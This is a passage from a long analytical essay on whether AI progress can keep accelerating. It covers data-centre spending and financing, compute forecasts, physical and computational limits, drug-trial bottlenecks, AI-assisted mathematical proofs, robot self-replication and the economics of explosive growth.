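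The trend could plausibly last another year. Bank of America expects the largest companies to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The German investor site aktiencheck.de reports in *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* that Nvidia's Colette Kress forecast about $1.3 trillion for the five largest.

Until recently, these companies could pay for all this from the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in August that this had already happened in the second quarter. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, also from aktiencheck.de, reports that Meta's spending passed its cash flow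 in the third quarter, about a year earlier than Epoch's trend for the company implied. The companies are still very profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

For the trend to continue, revenue would have to grow almost as fast as the spending. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, each dollar invested has to bring in about 26 cents a year after running costs. The $15 trillion would therefore have to earn about $4 trillion in 2031, or around a tenth of American output.

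In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's and Microsoft's main cloud businesses had combined revenue of $79 billion, or about $320 billion a year. This is before running costs and includes much revenue unrelated to AI. Amazon's revenue was growing by 39% a year and Microsoft's by 48%. At those rates, their combined revenue would reach about $1.9 trillion in five years. Google's cloud business, which doubled in a year, would add to this. Reaching $4 trillion after costs would still require faster growth than most of the industry has now.

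Some AI companies have grown much faster than that. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. For the whole industry to earn trillions, though, AI would have to replace a large amount of other spending or make the economy much larger. Epoch concludes that computing power can't keep growing rapidly for long unless AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The economic transformation described in the fourth claim would have to begin early enough to pay for the computing power that is supposed to produce it.

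Borrowing can cover the gap for a while. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt used to fund data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss on most of the chip loans if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest of these guaranteed loans but wanted 8.5% on the chip loans without a guarantee.

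Epoch takes this as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But the main guarantors, Broadcom and Google, also profit from the AI boom, so a slump that left Anthropic unable to pay would hurt them too. Investors are already more nervous. In October, Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in a day as it kept increasing its spending, even though it reported that its cloud revenue had doubled.

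### How Epoch's forecasts have held up

Epoch's 2024 study assumed that training runs would keep growing about fourfold a year. Grok 4 was a little ahead of that pace, and fourfold or fivefold annual growth from there would produce a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP during 2029. But developers have published little about the size of their training runs since early 2025, so outsiders can't confirm that the trend has continued.

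In April 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion, and again named electricity as the most likely obstacle, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That September, Epoch's *AI in 2030* concluded that growth in computing, investment, data and energy would probably continue until 2030. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons that growth might not continue.

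Spending has followed Epoch's projection so far, quadrupling between GPT-4's release and the spring of 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Wall Street analysts were too cautious, and raised their forecast for AI investment in 2026 from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July (The Next Web, 2026).

These are good results for the first two years of a six-year forecast, but the training run Epoch described is still 400 times as large as Grok 4's. In 2024 Epoch mostly asked what was physically possible and expected electricity to be the first limit. By 2026, memory was scarce and spending had exceeded cash flow, while new sites kept setting records for power. Money now looks more likely than electricity to end fivefold growth before 2030, although a shortage of either would worsen the other.

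### What better algorithms could get round

All of these limits could slow AI within five years, and some already do. Better algorithms would ease most of them, because a developer could get the same result with fewer chips.

| Limit | When it could slow progress | What better algorithms could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Now | Do more with each chip, though researchers still need chips for experiments |
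| Grid connections | Now, at particular sites | Reduce the power each task needs |
| Human text | Now | Learn more from the same text |
| Records of other people's work | When AI moves into new jobs | Learn from fewer records, but not from none |
| Money | From about 2027 | Make each improvement cheaper |

Suppose computing power for training grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold. Together they multiply a developer's effective computing power by 15 each year. If a shortage of money cut the growth in computing power to 1.5-fold, the combined growth would be 4.5-fold. Effective computing power would still grow, but much more slowly, doubling a little more than half as often. The slowdown would be greater if software progress depends on ever larger experiments.

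A software intelligence explosion would start with the chips, power stations and data centres that already exist, so a shortage of new ones couldn't stop it from starting. The limited number of existing chips could still hold it back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which an unlimited supply of brilliant automated researchers, with no added chips, could make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That figure depends on a guess about how well researchers can replace experiments, but even a much smaller speedup would fit several years of progress into one.

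### Physical limits

The first physical obstacle would be delay inside the computer. Training proceeds in steps, and each step must wait for signals from the previous one to travel between chips. Adding chips lets each step handle more data, but beyond some point the extra data improves the model little. Epoch estimated that this would cap training runs at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. If developers could afford to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, they would reach the lower figure in about 2031. Faster connections and different network layouts could raise the cap.

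Energy sets a more basic limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so each one uses about 100 million times that minimum. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, since a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the gap is still about 100,000-fold. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

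Conventional chips will stop improving long before that, because they need energy to charge their wires and to keep each signal stronger than the background noise. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. Efficiency has been improving by about 28% a year. At that rate the remaining gains would last until the mid-2040s, so this limit has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion happens by 2030.

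The human brain needs only 20 watts, but it is hard to say how its efficiency compares with a chip's. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that matching the brain would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At the middle of that range, 10¹⁵, the brain does about 17 times as much computing per joule as an H100, but at the bottom the H100 is already more efficient. On the middle estimate, a chip that reached the 200-fold limit would be about ten times as efficient as the brain.

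The brain's advantage in learning is much larger. At full power, Llama 3.1's 72 days of training would have used about 47 million kilowatt-hours. A person's brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly 13,000 times less. But Meta had to train the model only once, and every copy starts with everything it learned. With more than about 13,000 copies running, the training energy per copy is less than one person's brain uses in those twenty years.

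## How much can more intelligence achieve in the physical world?

If companies could run millions of copies of an AI as good as the best scientists, thinking would become cheap, but cells would still take days to grow. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei asked what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be, meaning how much faster a task goes when whoever is doing it gets smarter. He borrowed the idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei lists five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful:

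- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
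- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei considers only the physical laws absolute, and expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits over time. For example, AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or design a better instrument for collecting data.

### A century of biology in ten years

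He applies this to biology by imagining AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and most don't depend on each other, so AI could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so he forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and rarely work the first time.

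CRISPR, his main example of a late discovery, supports his argument less than he thinks. He says biologists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for gene editing. But the Japanese researchers who found it in 1987 saw only strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA. Biologists noticed only in the 2000s, once they had enough virus genomes to compare, that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Much of the delay therefore came from missing data. Gene editing followed in 2012, so smarter researchers might have saved several years, but probably not 25.

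### Drug trials

New medicines are a good test of Amodei's forecast because most of the waiting happens after the discovery. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for the industry:

| Stage | Usual length | Share of candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a drug for a chosen target | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 69% |
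| Phase 1, mainly testing safety in a few people | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2, the first real test of whether the drug works | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase 3, a large trial | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years from start to finish. If AI designed the drug instantly and nothing else changed, development would still take nine years, so it would be only 1.5 times as fast.

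Something close to this happened in 2020. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Authorisation was exceptionally quick because companies overlapped the trial phases and built factories before they had results, and because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked.

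Only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach patients. Better prediction could help most in Phase 2, where two thirds of drugs fail. If AI doubled the Phase 2 pass rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before.

Drugs that work better also need smaller trials. To detect a benefit reliably, a trial typically needs about

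*n* = 16/*d*²

patients in each group, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients (its standard deviation). A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one twice as effective needs 100. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work.

But a more effective drug isn't necessarily safer. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Some benefits also take years to appear. Researchers can save time by measuring an early sign, such as a change in the blood, but that sign may not predict whether patients will benefit. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial found that patients on two of the drugs were dying more than twice as often as those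 on a placebo. Researchers have to run at least one long trial to find out whether an early sign is reliable.

Early results for AI-designed drugs fit this picture. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2, which is about average. So far, AI seems to be better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will treat a disease. These samples are small, though, and companies may have started with easier targets.

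Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is one of the most promising drugs designed with AI. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the trial was too small to show that the drug works. That year Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its treatment for a brain disorder when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further, succeeding in two Phase 3 trials in 2025, though its designers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

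Amodei assumes a drug could get through the whole process in about a year. If it took nine years, only drugs AI designed in the first year or so would reach patients within his ten-year period. His forecast is therefore much more plausible for discoveries than for cures, unless regulators agree to much faster trials.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future. If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate would add about five days of useful forecast (1.5 × log₂10). Each further five days would require another tenfold improvement in accuracy, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

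The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large storms. Measuring ever smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less, and its total length never passes a fixed limit. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that limit at about two weeks, when good forecasts reached about ten days.

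The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast may be less firm than it seems. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI weather model to make forecasts with some skill more than 30 days ahead. But they chose the starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do.

Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that much of the world may be like this. He quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend too much on chance. Smith thinks individual human minds might already be close to the useful maximum at some tasks, but he adds that AI could still bring huge gains because companies can run as many copies of it as their chips allow. Copies would help with work that can be divided up, but even a million working together couldn't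 forecast next month's weather.

AI has still improved forecasts within the two-week limit. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures tested, and it produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. It gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, which is often enough information to decide whether to evacuate a town. Similarly, engineers can calculate a wing's average lift well enough to build an aircraft, even though they can't predict every swirl of air around the wing.

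### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems have an exact answer that would take far too long to find. In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, and has to decide whether any set of choices satisfies them all. With *n* choices there are 2^*n* combinations, so 300 choices give about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

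Cleverer methods avoid checking most of those combinations, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed for the hardest cases always grows exponentially. Computer scientists built many results on this Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI had disproved the hypothesis.

The proofs seem to have had no practical effect so far. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10,000 choices, which is more than any computer could store as a list. OpenAI's method still takes more than polynomial time, which means the time grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. As Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, it therefore leaves open whether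 problems like 3-SAT have fast solutions at all, the question known as P versus NP. But if the proofs hold, a limit that experts had believed in for 27 years does not exist.

People can often avoid such limits by accepting a nearly right answer. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also hard, but mathematicians have found a route through 1.9 million towns that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Predicting how a protein folds is just as hard in simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold does it well for most natural proteins, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably.

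Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. Random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the conditions in 3-SAT on average, and Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this is as hard as solving the problem exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that these results describe the worst cases. The cases people need to solve are often much easier.

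### What the atomic bomb cost

Even when scientists know what to build, building it may be most of the work. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.9 billion at the time. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's breakdown, 4% of this paid for Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, and 84% paid for the plants that produced uranium and plutonium (63% for Oak Ridge and 21% for Hanford). If the physicists had finished their designs in a day, they would still have had to wait for the plants to produce the material.

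But the 4% understates what more intelligence could have saved, because research also determines which plants to build. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built plants for several methods at once. About a quarter of the budget went to an electromagnetic plant that the government had almost entirely shut down by the end of 1946. The project also gave up on centrifuges, which later enriched uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the main plant's method used. A better-informed project might have been much cheaper, though engineers would still have needed to make centrifuges that could spin fast enough without breaking.

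### Mathematics moves faster

Mathematicians don't need factories or patients for their research, and computers can check their proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had run the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Claude had produced a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function in August. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Anthropic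 did not expect at the time that the methods behind that result would lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

Other claims from the autumn have passed fewer checks:

| Claim | Announced | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, with an outside force acting on the fluid | 8 September | Lean accepts the code, but the written proof differs from it |
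| OpenAI: 722 manuscripts on many problems | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Both have Lean versions; its proposers were helping to organise a review of OpenAI's |
| OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, but the written proof remained unpublished |
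| Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster: Navier–Stokes can break down with no outside force | 20 November | Nobody outside the team had checked it in the first days after the announcement |

The September result shows what Lean can miss. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, found that OpenAI's code often assumes stricter conditions than the written proof does. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), so the code and the written version may be different proofs. Separately, Buckmaster says OpenAI's AI followed a route that he and Alpöge were already working on. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

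The Yang–Mills proof covers only half of a prize problem. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that the other half is "pretty far off". He also doubts that the new proof will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory.

Checking a proof is also much faster than understanding it. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it pays. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*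 (2026).

A few famous results can't show whether discovery as a whole has sped up. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a METR study, examined the question more systematically, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time. It came out in August, before any of the results in the table. Computers can check much of the work in all three fields, unlike in medicine.

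### Could robots build more robots?

AI could do more physical work if it had more machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe a loop in which robots build factories and more robots, and expect it to develop in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

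A simple calculation shows what yearly doubling requires. If machines wear out at a rate *w* and their owners reinvest a share *s* of what they make, the stock of machines grows each year by

*g* = *sq* − *w*

where *q* is the value of a year's output divided by the cost of the machines. Across a modern economy, *q* is about a third if buildings and roads count as machines. Suppose robots did all the work, the owners reinvested everything, and 5% of the stock wore out each year. The stock would grow by 28% a year and double in just under three years. To double in one year, the machines would have to produce slightly more than their own cost every year. Factories that run day and night might manage this, since they need less capital for each dollar of output than housing does.

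Production has grown this fast before. The United States built about 5,900 aircraft in 1939 and 86,000 in 1943, nearly four doublings in four years. But the aircraft industry took workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy, which a loop covering the whole economy could not do. In 2024 the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years.

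Materials would be an early problem. A billion humanoid robots weighing 70 kilograms each would contain 70 million tonnes of material, less than 4% of the weight of the world's annual steel output. But if each robot needed 2 kilograms of strong rare-earth magnets, making those magnets would take about eight years at the current rate of production. New mines take around 16 years on average from discovery to production. AI and robots could shorten exploration and digging, but not necessarily the wait for permits.

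Running a billion robots at 500 watts each would take about 14% of the world's electricity, before counting the mines and factories that supply them. Solar panels could provide that electricity. In roughly a year, a panel produces as much energy as was used to make it, so solar power could also double every year, but only if nearly all its output went into making more panels.

Robots also have to become much more reliable. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. The robot maker Figure reported in 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours, and that the forearm was the part that broke down most often. Those hours equal about seven months of work for one person, and the robots spent them on a single repetitive task.

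Davidson and Hadshar can partly avoid this objection because people would do the physical work in the first stage they describe. Some bacteria also divide every 20 minutes, so rapid copying is physically possible. But bacteria find their food around them and don't need mines, power stations or chip factories. A doubling every few years seems easier to defend than one every few weeks, which depends on machines that nobody knows how to build.

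### What a superintelligence might still be unable to do

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider what an artificial superintelligence still could not do. They define superintelligence as an AI that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They think AI is unlikely to stop at human level, but say that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

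A far more intelligent AI would still have to run experiments in real time when a simulation wasn't accurate enough, as with living organisms, economies and the weather. Building things would take time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter might be impossible to make. Its measurements would never be perfectly precise, and there are mathematical problems that no computer can solve.

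According to the paper, nobody can be certain that a superintelligence could cure ageing, copy a human brain into a computer or return the climate to its pre-industrial state, and the known limits don't prove that it couldn't. A cure for ageing, for example, breaks no known law of physics, but it might take several rounds of trials that each last decades. The paper doesn't cover forecasts about robots.

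## Would very capable AI make the economy grow explosively?

Even without superintelligence, companies that could manufacture workers might make the economy grow explosively. At present, a company that builds a second factory has to hire people to run it, and the number of people grows slowly. In the textbook model of an economy,

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is the number of workers and *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of *K*. If *α* is 0.4, which is about right for the United States, doubling *K* with the same number of workers raises output by only 32%. Rich economies therefore rely on better technology to keep growing.

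In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. He argues that AI that could do every job would restore the loop that falling birth rates broke. Doubling the machines would double the workforce, which would be enough to double output. Some of the machines would also do research, and because everyone can use a new idea at once, output would more than double and growth would keep speeding up. Like Roodman, Davidson acknowledges that the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies is evidence against this.

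Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and examine nine objections to it, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and slow automation. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible if AI can replace people in most work, but don't think anyone should be confident of it.

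Full automation would not be enough by itself. The formula for robots that build robots, *g* = *sq* − *w*, also works for a whole economy that needs no human labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use typical American values, with a fifth of output invested, 5% of capital wearing out each year, and capital worth two and a half years' output. If machines did all the work but produced no more for their cost than today's capital does, growth would be

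0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year

Investing half of all output would raise this to 15%. Explosive growth also requires machine workers that are cheap relative to the value of their work. A robot that cost $50,000 and did $50,000 worth of work a year would be cheap enough, even if it wore out in five years, provided its owners reinvested half of what it earned.

Who owns the machines affects the growth rate, because rich owners tend to save more of their income than workers do. If machines took people's wages, there could still be buyers for the output, because the money from each sale is income for somebody, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. Lost wages would hold growth back only if the owners did none of these.

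Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models depend on a knife-edge assumption. If doubling the machines yields even slightly less than double the output, growth from investment eventually fades. That could easily happen, because production also needs land, and nobody can manufacture more of it. But growth may take a long time to fade. Suppose output is proportional to *K*^0.95, where *K* is the number of machines. Each doubling of the machines would then reduce output per machine by 3.4%. After ten doublings, output per machine would be 29% lower, but the economy would be about 700 times as large.

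### Weak links

Luis Garicano told Persuasion that a radiologist spends only about 30% of his time looking at scans. Even if AI read every scan instantly, the rest of the job would still limit how much he gets done. Economists call such bottlenecks weak links.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 study. They found that bottlenecks might restrain growth, though it could still explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas completely. How tightly a weak link binds depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is 0.5, the calculation is simple:

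1/*Y* = (1 − *s*)/*H* + *s*/*M*

Here *H* is the output of the tasks people still do, *M* is the output of the automated tasks, and *s* is the automated tasks' share of costs before automation. All three outputs start at 1. If the automated tasks become infinitely productive, the last term disappears and *Y* rises to 1/(1 − *s*). Making half of all tasks infinitely productive therefore only doubles output. For any elasticity *σ* below 1, the gain is

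(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

This assumes that the remaining tasks get no extra workers. If everyone whose job disappeared moved into those tasks and did them as well as the existing workers, the tasks would get 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour, and output would rise by that factor again. The table shows both cases for an economy where wages are initially the only cost.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
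|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the output | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Both camps can use these numbers. Infinitely good AI in half the economy would double output, but that amounts to less than three years of growth at 30%, not a lasting explosion. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. But if the elasticity is 0.5, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by ten, automating the next 9% multiplies it by ten again, and the limit disappears when nothing is left to automate. Someone who expects complete automation can therefore accept the weak-links argument and still expect explosive growth.

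Jones and Tonetti think an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 is realistic. Economists' estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are nearly always below 1. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because those estimates include cases where a machine takes over a task. With an elasticity of 0.3, making every task now done by software infinitely productive would add less than 2% to American output. Doing the same for all office and other mental work, roughly a third of the economy, would add nearly 20%.

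Some weak links might be permanent. Jones and Tonetti's possible examples are comforting a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten, and professional sport. In some of these, customers may want a person even if a machine could do the job. But growth could still be explosive for a while even if a few tasks always needed people. If those tasks made up 5% of initial costs and the elasticity were 0.3, output could rise 72-fold once all workers had moved into them. At 30% growth a year, that would take about sixteen years. If the displaced workers couldn't move, output could rise only 3.6-fold.

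### Baumol and the price of computing

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needed as many musicians as it had in Beethoven's day. Their pay had still risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise they would have taken other jobs. Work that doesn't become more productive therefore gets more expensive compared with work that does, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

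Raising productivity in some tasks also shifts spending towards the parts of the economy that improve slowly. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and half of all tasks become ten times as productive. Output rises by 82%, but the improved tasks' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. Doubling their productivity from there adds less than 5% to output.

Something like this has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% today, even though chips kept improving. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), says a modern desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive".

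This also affects how statisticians measure growth, because they weight each product by its share of spending. If computing output doubled every year but accounted for only 3% of spending, it would add about three percentage points to annual growth. Official growth figures could therefore look ordinary while some parts of the economy changed radically.

Computers are a weaker precedent for AI that can take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity, which is the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, would not have happened. On their account, growth has come mostly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. AI would speed this up if it kept taking over tasks that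 people still do.

That estimate depends on a shaky measurement. Nobody has reliable records of which tasks companies automated and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If they halve ChatGPT's rate of automation, their minimum estimate of the yearly advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

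### How quickly would machines have to take over?

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. In one scenario, automation continues as it has across American business, and growth rises only from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some tasks. If people always had to do 3% of tasks, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

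A formula in the paper helps to explain the difference. As long as owners build enough machines to keep capital's share of income steady,

growth of output per person ≈ 0.5% + *x*/(1 − *σ*)

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The simulations start with *x* at about 1.7% for business as a whole and 4% for the computer industry. For growth of 30%, *x* would have to be about 18%, more than four times the computer industry's rate. After ten years at that pace, people would have about a sixth of their present tasks left.

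Explosive growth can therefore happen despite weak links if automation is fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes roughly this argument in reply to Jones. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, partly because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics. He reasoned that if a singularity were coming, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Futurism reported that two of the seven tests in an early version of the paper, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, pointed towards a singularity.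 Both shares were rising so slowly that they implied a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this approach with twelve indicators. On 1 July 2026, it rated them as follows:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
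| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital; energy use |

No indicator pointed the other way, but the researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". They rate an indicator as strong evidence if it is higher than 95% of simulations based on its behaviour up to 2019, and at least mild if it is higher than 80%. Six of the twelve indicators are rated mild or strong, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but all three measures of growth look normal. The method also deliberately counts trends that began before modern AI. Capital's share of income, for example, had already been rising for years, so its strong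 rating is little evidence of what AI has done since.

One of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity is whether capital is growing faster than output. Stanford dropped this test because the opposite might happen. In a fully automated economy, each machine would probably produce more and more, so output would eventually grow faster than capital.

Any such test may also give little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything. So normal growth figures are good evidence that an explosion hasn't started, but much weaker evidence that one won't.

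### From 0.1% to 100% a year

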